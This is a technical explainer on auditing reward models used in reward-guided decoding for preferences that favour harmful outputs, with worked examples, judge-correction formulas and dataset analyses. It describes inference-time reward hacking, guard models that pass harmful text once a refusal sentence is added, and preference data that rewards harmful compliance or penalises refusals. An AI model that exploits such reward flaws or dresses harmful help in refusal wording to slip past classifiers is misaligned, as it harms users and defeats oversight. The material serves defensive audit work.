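# Auditing reward models for preferences that coincide with harm

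## Why a decoder needs its reward model checked for harm

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers first built reward models to train chatbots. They now also use them during generation, to choose or steer a language model's outputs without changing its weights. This is called reward-guided decoding, and the procedure that does the choosing is the decoder. It avoids retraining, but if the reward model gives high scores to some harmful responses, the decoder will favour them, even ones the language model would almost never have produced unaided. Before the reward model is put to use, an audit for harm tries to find such responses and estimate how often the decoder would return them.

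*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which surveys decoders of this kind, observes that maximising user preference alone does not reliably prevent toxic, misleading or otherwise harmful text.

### The base model and the reward model

The base model is the language model the decoder samples from. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible response y, and it generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It may be only pretrained or already tuned to follow instructions; "base" means only that the reward has not yet changed its probabilities. Many papers call it the reference policy.

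An auditor also needs a harm judge, which is a person, a classifier or another language model that labels each output harmful or safe. The judge must be independent of the reward model under audit, because otherwise the audit would compare the model with itself.

As *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes the usual construction of a reward model, developers take an instruction-tuned transformer and replace the layer that scores possible next tokens with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on comparisons. Annotators, human or AI, see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two rewards into a predicted choice:

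P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two responses get equal rewards, the reward model predicts that each will win half the time. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that it will win 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

This formula uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 3 may not mean the same thing on two different prompts. The comparisons also determine the reward only for the kinds of responses that annotators saw. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reflect this limit in their theory by assuming that a learned reward is accurate on typical outputs of the base model. A decoder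 searches for outputs with exceptional scores, where that assumption gives the least assurance that the reward is accurate.

### How a decoder turns scores into outputs

The simplest decoder, best-of-N, draws N complete responses from the base model, scores each, and returns the one with the highest reward. A gentler version, soft best-of-N, picks one of the N at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be chosen.

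Theory mostly works with a smoother object, the reward-tilted distribution:

p_β(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature β sets how much the reward counts. With a very large β, the tilted distribution hardly differs from the base model, and as β approaches zero, nearly all probability moves to the highest-scoring responses. The tilted distribution also exactly maximises a common training objective, the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another.

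Notation varies between papers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses λ for the β used here. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses β for the inverse of this quantity, so a larger value gives the reward more influence. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses λ for the same inverse.

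No practical decoder samples exactly from the tilted distribution. Khalaf and colleagues explain that exact sampling would require summing over every possible continuation to choose even the next token, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

Sequential Monte Carlo offers an approximation. The decoder keeps a population of, say, 100 partial outputs. At each step it extends each one with a token or a block of tokens from the base model, then updates its weight according to how promising the extension makes it. When a few partial outputs hold most of the weight, the decoder resamples 100 from the population in proportion to weight, which copies the promising candidates and drops the poor ones. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the effective sample size to decide when to resample. This is one divided by the sum of the squared normalised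 weights, so it equals 100 when all weights are equal and 1 when one output holds all the weight. It is hard to judge how promising an unfinished text is. Scoring the prefix alone takes little compute but can misdirect the intermediate steps, so Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also estimate future reward from sampled continuations. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, instead train "twist functions" to predict it, and show that the method can be used to seek out undesirable outputs. Because the decoder copies promising candidates early, it can find responses that 100 independent draws would probably have missed.

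### The quantity an audit must estimate

How much harm does tilting add or remove? Fix one prompt and let the harm judge divide the base model's outputs into harmful and safe. The tilted probability of harm is the sum of p(y | x) · exp(r/β) over the harmful outputs, divided by Z. That sum equals the base probability of harm times the average of exp(r/β) among harmful outputs. The same holds for the safe outputs, with the same Z. Dividing one expression by the other cancels Z and leaves

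odds of harm after tilting = odds of harm before × E[exp(r/β) | harmful] / E[exp(r/β) | safe]

where E[· | harmful] is the average over harmful outputs of the base model, and likewise for safe ones. The odds of harm are its probability divided by the probability of a safe output; when harm is rare, odds and probability nearly coincide.

So the base model's low harm rate stays low after tilting only if the ratio on the right is near or below 1. A ratio of 2 roughly doubles a small harm rate, and a ratio of 50 turns odds of 1 to 50 into even odds. If every harmful output scores below every safe one, the ratio is below 1 at every β and the decoder makes the system safer.

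Both averages are taken under the base model, so an auditor can estimate them from ordinary samples without running the decoder. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that tilting changes the average of any second score by the covariance, under the base model, between that score and the normalised weight exp(r/β)/Z. If the second score is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for safe ones, this covariance is the change in the harm rate. They also show that the sample estimate converges to the true value as the number of samples grows, but this gives little indication of how many samples are enough when a rare group of outputs carries most of the weight.

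The ratio is specific to a given β and prompt. Adding a constant to all rewards for the prompt leaves it unchanged, but doubling them has the same effect as halving β, so β can't be interpreted without knowing the reward model's scale. Best-of-N is unaffected by rescaling because, as Sriraman and Block point out, it depends only on the order of the scores. For a whole workload, the auditor should calculate the tilted harm rate for each prompt and then average the rates. Each prompt has its own Z, and pooling all outputs into one calculation would let prompts with generally high rewards dominate the result.

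### A worked example

Suppose the base model's outputs for one prompt fall into three groups, one of which is a high-reward harmful cluster. This cluster is a set of similar outputs that the harm judge labels harmful and the reward model scores above most safe outputs.

| Group | Probability under base model | Reward | Probability × exp(r/β), β = 1 | Probability × exp(r/β), β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
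| Safe | 98% | 0 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Ordinary harmful | 1.8% | −1 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Harmful cluster | 0.2% | +3 | 0.040 | 0.807 |

At β = 1 the harmful groups hold 0.047 of a total of 1.027, a harm rate of about 4.6%. At β = 0.5 they hold 0.809 of 1.789, or 45%. Best-of-N is as easy to work out: it returns the cluster whenever at least one of its N draws lands there, which happens with probability 1 − 0.998^N. (It also returns harm when every draw is harmful, which matters only for very small N.)

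| Decoder | Harm rate | Odds of harm relative to base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2.0% | 1 |
| Tilting, β = 4 | 1.8% | 0.91 |
| Tilting, β = 2 | 2.0% | 0.99 |
| Tilting, β = 1 | 4.6% | 2.3 |
| Tilting, β = 0.5 | 45% | 40 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.4% | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.0% | 0.99 |
| Best-of-100 | 18% | 11 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 86% | 314 |

This reward model would pass most routine checks. It gives harmful outputs an average reward of −0.6, against 0 for safe ones. Suppose an auditor tests it on contrastive pairs, each made of two responses to one prompt that differ in harmfulness and as little as possible in anything else. Suppose also that the harmful responses come from the two groups in the proportions in which the base model produces them. The margin of a pair, which is the reward of the safe response minus that of the harmful one, is then +1 in nine pairs out of ten and −3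 in the tenth. The harm preference rate, meaning the share of pairs in which the harmful response scores higher, is 10%, and the average margin is +0.6. The model does even better on an error measure that Sriraman and Block recommend, which is how often the learned reward and the true one disagree about two random outputs of the base model. If the true reward depends only on harm, this error is about 0.4%.

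These checks count outputs or average their rewards, whereas the decoder averages exponentials. At β = 0.5, each output in the cluster gets a weight of exp(6), about 403 times that of a safe output. The cluster as a whole becomes as likely as the safe outputs when its lead in reward reaches β times the logarithm of the ratio of their base probability to its own. Here the ratio is 490 and its logarithm is about 6.2, so the required lead is 3.1, just above the cluster's actual lead of 3. Making the cluster ten times rarer would raise the required lead by only 1.15. The upper tail, meaning outputs with rewards above some high threshold, therefore determines the outcome even though it holds very little probability. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) makes this point about reward hacking at generation time in general.

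A small trial can also be misleading. Best-of-2 cuts the harm rate from 2% to 0.4%, because it usually discards the ordinary harmful outputs and rarely draws one from the cluster. Someone who tested the decoder at N = 2 would see the harm rate fall fivefold, but deploying it at N = 100 would raise the rate ninefold. Khalaf and colleagues describe this pattern, in which true quality first improves and then falls while the reward keeps rising. They compare it to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the most. How soon quality starts to fall depends on the base probability of the exploit and the number of draws, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes of best-of-N.

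### Why good results elsewhere do not settle the matter

A reward model that has caused no trouble in reinforcement learning may still cause harm in a decoder, because training can leave a fault dormant that decoding brings out. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy-gradient training, the usual way to update a language model with rewards, and proves that wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect the result. An output's influence on the update shrinks with its probability, so a high reward on something the model almost never writes has little effect. The proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt, and the longer training lasts, the rarer the outputs must be. Tilting, by contrast, multiplies even a rare output's probability by the full exp(r/β), and best-of-N returns a rare output whenever it is drawn and scores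 highest.

Ranking accuracy, the standard benchmark figure, is relevant in principle. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-N. But the proof covers only perfect ranking. Between 90% and 100% accuracy, the result depends on which pairs the model gets wrong, and the accuracy figure counts all errors equally.

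Knowing that the decoder stays close to the base model does not help much either. For a fixed set of prompts, a KL divergence of κ limits the change in harm rate to at most √(κ/2). This bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) sets out. In the worked example, the divergence at β = 1 is only about 0.08, but the bound still allows the harm rate to rise by 21 percentage points. The actual rise is 2.6 points, which more than doubles the harm rate. At β = 0.5, the divergence is about 2.1 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it places no limit on the harm rate. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports experiments showing that when a few outputs carry extreme rewards, optimisation can exploit flaws in the reward model while staying relatively close to the base model in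 KL divergence.

### Three ways in which reward and harm coincide

A reward model can score a harmful output highly for different reasons, and the reason determines which test will reveal the problem and what might fix it.

The reward model may give a high score to compliance with a harmful request. Annotators who reward helpfulness train it to score a full answer above a refusal, which is right for most prompts. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a reward of this form, with 1 for a fully helpful response and 0 for a full refusal, but applies a separate safety reward to harmful prompts. A decoder that used the helpfulness score on every prompt would rank full compliance with a dangerous request highest. In such a case, the reward model may detect the harm but give it too little weight.

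A reward model sometimes rewards a feature that harmful outputs happen to have, such as length, tidy formatting or a confident tone. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this by splitting the reward into true acceptability and a spurious part. In its numerical illustration, a response with a base probability of 2% has the lowest acceptability of three but the highest reward, because of the spurious part. Average acceptability is 0.743 under the base model and falls towards 0.4 as the temperature goes to zero. Wahi describes a production case of automatic prompt rewriting, which concerns quality rather than harm. One revision raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, but precision in finding defects did not change. If a harmful response's higher reward comes from such a feature, it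 should lose that lead when the auditor gives the safe response the same length, layout or wording.

The reward model may also fail to detect the harm, because judging the response takes expert knowledge or because the harm lies in a consequence not stated in the text. If harmful outputs earn the same distribution of rewards as safe ones, the ratio in the odds formula is 1 and tilting leaves the harm rate unchanged. But the rate rises if the harmful responses score higher on other grounds, for example when they are fluent and complete and the safe alternatives are curt refusals. A separate safety filter does not remove the problem if it also misses some harms. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines how a learned filter lets some unsafe outputs through and how reranking by reward can then make them increasingly likely to be selected.

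The three causes often act together, and a single cluster may owe its score to all of them.

### The order of the audit

The auditor first defines harm and decides who or what will label it, because every later number depends on those labels. The auditor then checks the reward model's training data and starting model for likely faults, tests for those faults on contrastive pairs, and looks at the safety subsets of public benchmarks for comparison. Next, the auditor samples from the base model to find clusters of harmful, high-reward responses and to estimate the averages in the odds formula. With those averages, the auditor can predict the decoder's harm rate at the planned β or N. The last step is to search for rewarded harm that is too rare to appear in ordinary samples.

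## Deciding what counts as harm and who labels it

### Categories of harm

The auditor first lists the kinds of content that count as harmful. Public benchmarks offer ready-made lists. HarmBench, a set of prompts for testing whether language models refuse harmful requests, has seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. The auditor should adapt such a list to the product and, for each category, say how much detail makes a text harmful. For example, a working method for breaking into a network might count as harmful, but not the kind of general account found in textbooks.

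Auditors should report results separately for each category of harm. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed how 81 language models handled 398 HarmBench items and found that a single tendency to refuse could not explain the results. A statistical model with separate scores for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted unseen results better. Copyright was the most distinct of the three, probably because reproducing protected text depends on what a model has memorised. The study covered language models, but a reward model can be just as uneven across categories, and an average over all items would hide the differences. HarmBench has 100 copyright items and 25 harassment items, so an average would give copyright four times the weight of harassment.

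Faults that fit no category tend to disappear from the results. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food-ordering chatbot whose automated judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or the order confirmation, 113 of them under brand voice.

### Prompts and the responses that should win

The audit needs clearly harmful, borderline and benign prompts, plus a sample of what the product's users are likely to ask. The auditor can estimate the harm rate in deployment only from the sample of expected use. The other prompts are picked to expose faults, so their proportions are arbitrary.

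Borderline prompts take the most care. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) created 45 neutrally worded questions that someone might ask for a good or a bad reason. For example, an employer might ask how to check a person's academic record, and so might someone planning to break into a university's database. They kept a question only when at least five of six annotators agreed on the intent behind both the benign and the malicious version.

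For each kind of prompt, the auditor then decides which response should score highest. Many benchmarks use little more than the rule that refusal should score higher than compliance. A reward model that preferred refusals for every prompt would pass such a test perfectly and make the decoder useless. The rule also doesn't rank responses that fall between refusal and full compliance. The following ranking is one reasonable alternative.

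| Prompt | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | Refusal with a reason or a safe alternative | Bare refusal, or general information with nothing usable | Usable help with the harm |
| Borderline | Partial help that leaves out the dangerous detail | Redirection to a safer topic, then refusal | Usable help with the harm |
| Benign | Full answer | Partial answer, then refusal | Harmful content that nobody asked for |

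The auditor should settle on a ranking before anyone looks at the scores. The harm preference rate should include only pairs with one harmful and one safe response. When a reward model prefers partial help to a refusal and both are safe, the difference is a matter of style. Preferring a refusal to a full answer on a benign prompt is over-refusal, which should be reported as a separate figure.

### How users and reward models rank refusals

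Zheng and colleagues also measured what people think of responses between direct refusal and full compliance. They asked 480 participants to play users with benign or malicious motives and to rate eight responses each, 3,840 in all. The responses came in five styles: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance meant general information without actionable detail or any statement of refusal.

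On a seven-point scale of satisfaction, full compliance averaged 5.5, partial compliance 4.1, explained refusals and redirections 2.8 each, and direct refusals 2.1. Ratings of ethical appropriateness ranged less widely, from 6.0 for full compliance to 3.6 for direct refusal, with partial compliance at 5.3. Response style explained about 22% of the variation in the ethical ratings, while the user's motive explained 0.04%.

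The researchers then had five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, score the five styles. When the researchers stated a malicious motive for a neutral question, most scorers shifted their preference from compliance towards direct or explained refusal. The scorers disagreed on a second set of 440 prompts that look harmful on the surface. The reward models QRM-Gemma and tulu ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. Partial compliance, the refusal style that users liked best, often scored worst. A developer who swapped one of these reward models for another could therefore change how a decoder handles dangerous requests without noticing.

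These results concern style more than harm. The researchers screened the responses for harmful content, so "full compliance" in the user study never meant a dangerous answer. Popularity can't define harm either, because participants playing malicious users also liked compliance. An auditor can rank every safe response above every harmful one, then use such ratings to rank the safe responses. But even among safe responses, partial compliance as the study defined it is deliberately vague while appearing cooperative. An auditor who values candour might prefer a partial answer that admits to leaving something out, which the study did not test.

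### Choosing a harm judge

A harm judge that is a separate model may still make the same errors as the reward model if the two share a starting model or training data, or if both tend to treat polite text as safe. The judge will then tend to miss harm in the outputs that the reward model overrates, and the audit will wrongly report that high-reward outputs are harmless.

People can apply a written policy to unusual cases and, with the right expertise, recognise harm that a layperson would miss. They are also slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an automated judge calibrated on imperfect human labels is calibrated to the annotators rather than to the truth. An auditor who knows the annotators' error rates can correct for this, but the correction assumes that the annotators and the judge err independently on any given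 kind of output, which does not hold when the same text fools both.

Safety classifiers, often called guard models, need little enough compute to label every output, but they have their own definitions of harm. A general language model can apply the auditor's definition instead, but superficial wording can sway its judgments. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 such judges using 2,303 pairs of responses, each labelled by three people. One test paired each response with a copy that was identical except for an apology added at the start. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic copy safer. Swapping the order of two different responses changed some judges' results by up to 30%.

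Judges that agreed more with people were not consistently harder to fool. This makes sense if most safe responses in the labelled data contain an apology, because a judge can then match the human labels by looking for apologies. Panels of several judges did better but were still sensitive to wording. The study used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, and an auditor can check by repeating the test on any candidate judge in an afternoon.

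### Refusal wording that hides harm

Guard models have a similar weakness. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) took 282 responses labelled harmful from a public test set and added a sentence declining the request, leaving the rest unchanged. They tried three such sentences on nine guard models and counted a failure when at least one changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "unharmful". As a control, they did the same with three sentences that contained no refusal. The table gives all figures as shares of the 282 responses, with the added sentence at the start of each response.

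| Guard model | Caught when unaltered | Lost after a refusal sentence | Lost after a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 76% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| LlamaGuard3 1B | 64% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| LlamaGuard3 8B | 62% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 77% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
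| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 65% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught two thirds of the unaltered harmful responses, but only about 30% stayed flagged with each of the three refusal sentences added. On a second test set, it lost 59% of its detections when the sentence came at the end of the response. Even without added text, these guards missed between 19% and 38% of the harmful responses.

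The likely cause is the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". The two Nemotron models, which lost little more to refusals than to control sentences, were trained on a dataset with a wider variety of safe responses. The guards also differ in other ways, and some developers have not disclosed their data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training data. Feng and colleagues partly fixed the problem by switching off a small set of internal components, which cut the average loss across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%.

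The dangerous case for an audit is a response that opens with a refusal and then gives harmful help anyway. The refusal may lead a reward model trained to favour refusals to score the response highly, just as it leads the guard to pass it. The labelling instructions should therefore ask separately whether the text refuses and whether any part of it is harmful. The auditor can test the judge by adding refusals to texts known to be harmful. During the audit, it helps to run the judge a second time with the refusal sentences removed and have a person review any output whose verdict changes.

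### From flagged outputs to a harm rate

Suppose the base model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are harmful. The judge flags 90% of harmful outputs (its sensitivity) and 5% of safe ones (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, a total of 585. The apparent harm rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flagged outputs are harmful.

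If the two error rates are known, a standard formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen correction, recovers the true rate:

true harm rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The corrected harm rate here is (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 1%. In practice, the auditor estimates the error rates from a subsample that people have checked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to carry the uncertainty in those estimates into the result. This uncertainty is considerable when harm is rare. If the auditor had estimated the false-alarm rate at 5.85% instead of 5%, the corrected harm rate would have been zero.

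Another method, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the judge's average error on a random human-checked subsample. In a subsample of 500 outputs, the judge would flag about 29 and people would find about 5 harmful. The average error is then 4.85 percentage points, so the estimate again falls from 5.85% to 1%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. But it needs a subsample with the same share of harm as the full set, while Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen works without this if the judge's error rates are the same in both.

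In this example, both methods are less precise than using the human labels alone. With 500 human-checked outputs, the published variance formulas give a 95% margin of error of about ±2.3 points for Rogan–Gladen and ±2.0 for prediction-powered inference. The 500 human labels alone give ±0.9, because the judge's false alarms add more noise than its verdicts remove. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference, which gives the judge's verdicts less weight, has a margin of about ±0.8, only slightly better than the human labels alone.

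When harm is rare, the judge is more useful for deciding what people should read. They could check all 585 flagged outputs, which would find the 90 harmful ones, and then check a random 500 of the 9,415 that the judge passed. Only 10 of those 9,415 are harmful, so the sample will more likely than not contain none. If so, the usual 95% upper limit on the harm rate among passed outputs is 3 in 500, or about 56 of the 9,415. That puts the overall harm rate between 0.9% and about 1.5%.

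### Missed harm in the upper tail

These calculations count every missed harmful output equally, but a decoder that selects for reward is more likely to produce some of them than others. In the worked example of the previous section, the high-reward harmful cluster makes up a tenth of the base model's harmful outputs. A judge that misses all of this cluster and no other harmful outputs therefore has a sensitivity of 90%, the same as a judge that misses one harmful output in ten at random.

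At β = 0.5, the true harm rate after tilting is 45%. Leaving false alarms aside, an auditor whose judge misses 10% of harmful outputs at random would estimate it at 41%. If the judge instead misses the cluster, the estimate is 0.14%, and correcting for 90% sensitivity raises it only to 0.15%. The correction fails because it applies the judge's average error rate to the cluster, where the judge is always wrong. Best-of-100 would return an output from the cluster 18% of the time, and this judge would flag almost none of those outputs, whether it was used for labeling or filtering.

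The auditor therefore needs to know the judge's sensitivity in the upper tail, which a random subsample will hardly ever reach. On average, only one in 500 random outputs from the base model would come from the cluster. People should read the highest-scoring outputs for each prompt, whatever the judge's verdict, and a random sample of the rest. If the auditor records how likely each output was to be chosen for checking, weighting by the inverse of that probability corrects for the oversampling.

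Auditors can then estimate error rates separately for high and low rewards, as far as the number of labels allows. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that 48 calibration items per experimental arm, used to estimate a scorer's error rates, were too few for a precise corrected figure. If the judge flags none of the harmful outputs in a reward band, no correction can recover their number from its verdicts, so people have to label that band themselves. Zhang and colleagues encountered this limit when an automated check flagged none of 100 conversations in which people had confirmed 23 defects.

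## Tracing the reward model's preferences to its data and starting model

A reward model's preference data and starting language model give clues about where it may reward harm, and an auditor can collect these clues before scoring any responses. The auditor should turn each clue into a hypothesis specific enough for a test to disprove, for example that the reward model scores compliance above refusal when a user asks for sexual content.

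### Who chose, and under what instructions

Paid annotators who follow a written policy may have very different preferences from users who vote on answers to their own questions. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A visitor who asked for something harmful has a reason to vote for the model that supplied it. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites an analysis by Pasch (2025) of about 50,000 Arena votes, in which the win rate fell from 36% to 8% when a response refused on ethical grounds. Pasch made no causal adjustment, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of the drop.

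Some developers take preferences from chat logs instead, treating praise or continued use as approval. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of real conversations. They found that prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and noticed that users tended to praise models for going along with inappropriate requests. But refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common among praised answers as among criticised ones.

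Kireyev measured how refusals affect continued use by comparing near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 7 of 13 combinations of model and dataset, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. A reward model trained to predict continued use could therefore learn to penalise refusals on one service and not on another.

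The instructions given to annotators matter as much as who the annotators are. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the HH-RLHF dataset, for which crowdworkers held two kinds of conversation with language models. In one, they asked for help and chose the more helpful response at each step. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful response. Anyone who trains a reward model on the raw choices must reverse those from the second kind, and an auditor should read a few dozen pairs to confirm that the better response is marked as preferred. Even when the labels are correct, both responses in a pair may be harmful. Training on such a pair raises the reward of the milder response relative to the worse one, without comparing either to a refusal.

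*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, found that the dataset had quality problems and was not based on an adequate concept of harmlessness. Developers had used it to train more than 200 models.

The auditor also needs to know whether annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness together or separately. If they gave one combined label, someone has already decided which matters more when the two conflict, and the auditor has to find out who decided and how. If they gave separate labels, the developer decides, often just by choosing how many pairs of each kind to include in the training data. A reward model trained mostly on helpfulness pairs may have seen few dangerous requests.

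### Finding preferences that nobody thought to look for

Nobody can read a hundred thousand pairs, and searching them for known problems misses any others. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) shows how to describe a dataset without choosing the features in advance. It distinguishes measurable preferences, the ways in which the paired responses differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict the annotators' choices. If the two responses in every pair are equally harmful, a reward model can't learn a preference for or against harm from the dataset.

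The method has three steps.

1. An embedding model converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. Here it has 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. A positive value means that the first response has more of the feature, and a negative value means that the second does.
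2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference in a phrase, such as "refuses user's request". Another language model then looks at 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the phrase better. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the annotators' choices:

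P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·z + c·ℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, which the researchers include because annotators often favour longer answers. A negative b means annotators tend to reject responses with the feature. The researchers also convert b into the difference in win rate between pairs where the first response has more of the feature and pairs where the second does, at equal length.

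The features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model fine-tuned on the same data scored 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of what it had learned. The share was 93% on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so an auditor who relied on the readable features of HH-RLHF would miss most of what a reward model learns from it.

### Seven datasets with conflicting preferences

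Movva and colleagues analysed Arena, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 preference mixture, PRISM, Community Alignment and a collection of Reddit comments. In four of these, they found features that directly concern harmful content, sexual content or refusals.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
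| Arena | Contains no sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Explains how to commit or hide wrongdoing | −30 | 19% |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils a request that breaks content guidelines | +10 | 15% |

Annotators for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF usually rejected harmful help, while the labels in Arena and Tulu 3 tend to favor it. Developers often mix such datasets, so the reward model's preferences may depend on the proportions.

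Arena's aversion to refusals was the strongest of its 22 features. The researchers found that the pairs where it was most active paired correct refusals of toxic requests with answers that were often unsafe, and that voters had overwhelmingly chosen the less safe answer. The preference for sexual content remained after they removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal, so dislike of refusals can't fully explain it.

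The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate of how these votes could affect a decoder. A gap of 31 points means the refusal wins about 34.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward 0.64 lower than the other response's. At β = 0.5, tilting by that difference multiplies the odds of the other response over the refusal by about 3.6. Some pairs have much larger gaps than this average. If voters choose the unsafe answer 95% of the time on the worst pairs, its reward lead is about 3, the same as the harmful cluster's lead in the worked example.

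PRISM, Community Alignment and Reddit yielded no feature about fulfilling harmful requests, but their other preferences can still suggest hypotheses. PRISM's annotators, who discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, strongly preferred an informative answer to a refusal or a brief acknowledgement (+44 points). This preference is reasonable on those subjects, but a reward model might extend it to dangerous requests. Other strong effects have little to do with harm. For example, Community Alignment's annotators rejected answers that stressed sustainability (−34 points), apparently because it was irrelevant to the prompts.

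### Relabelling as a repair

Once the auditor has found a fault in the data, the developer can change the labels and train again. Movva and colleagues did this with Arena. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model. They measured how often it chose the right response on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark on which guessing scores 25%.

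Without relabelling, the reward model scored 8.9% on the safety questions. A score so far below chance means that it had learned to prefer the wrong responses. With 1,000 labels swapped, it scored 46.2%. This is a large gain for so few changes, since the two Arena releases held roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering, but the model still chose wrongly on more than half of the safety questions. Its accuracy on the benchmark's other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

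Swapping labels also assumes that the refusal should have been preferred. One of the pairs that activated the feature most strongly involved a darkly comic interview that hints at cannibalism, which many content policies would allow. Training a reward model to prefer a refusal in that case could make it over-refuse, and math scores would not reveal this. The auditor should check a sample of the pairs against the ranking of responses fixed at the start of the audit and test the retrained model on benign prompts.

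Held-out Arena votes are a poor test of the repair because they contain the same fault, so a better reward model may agree with them less. The fault also distorts the public chatbot ratings based on these votes. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings of 30 chatbots with 1,000 labels swapped, 16 ratings changed by at least 50 points.

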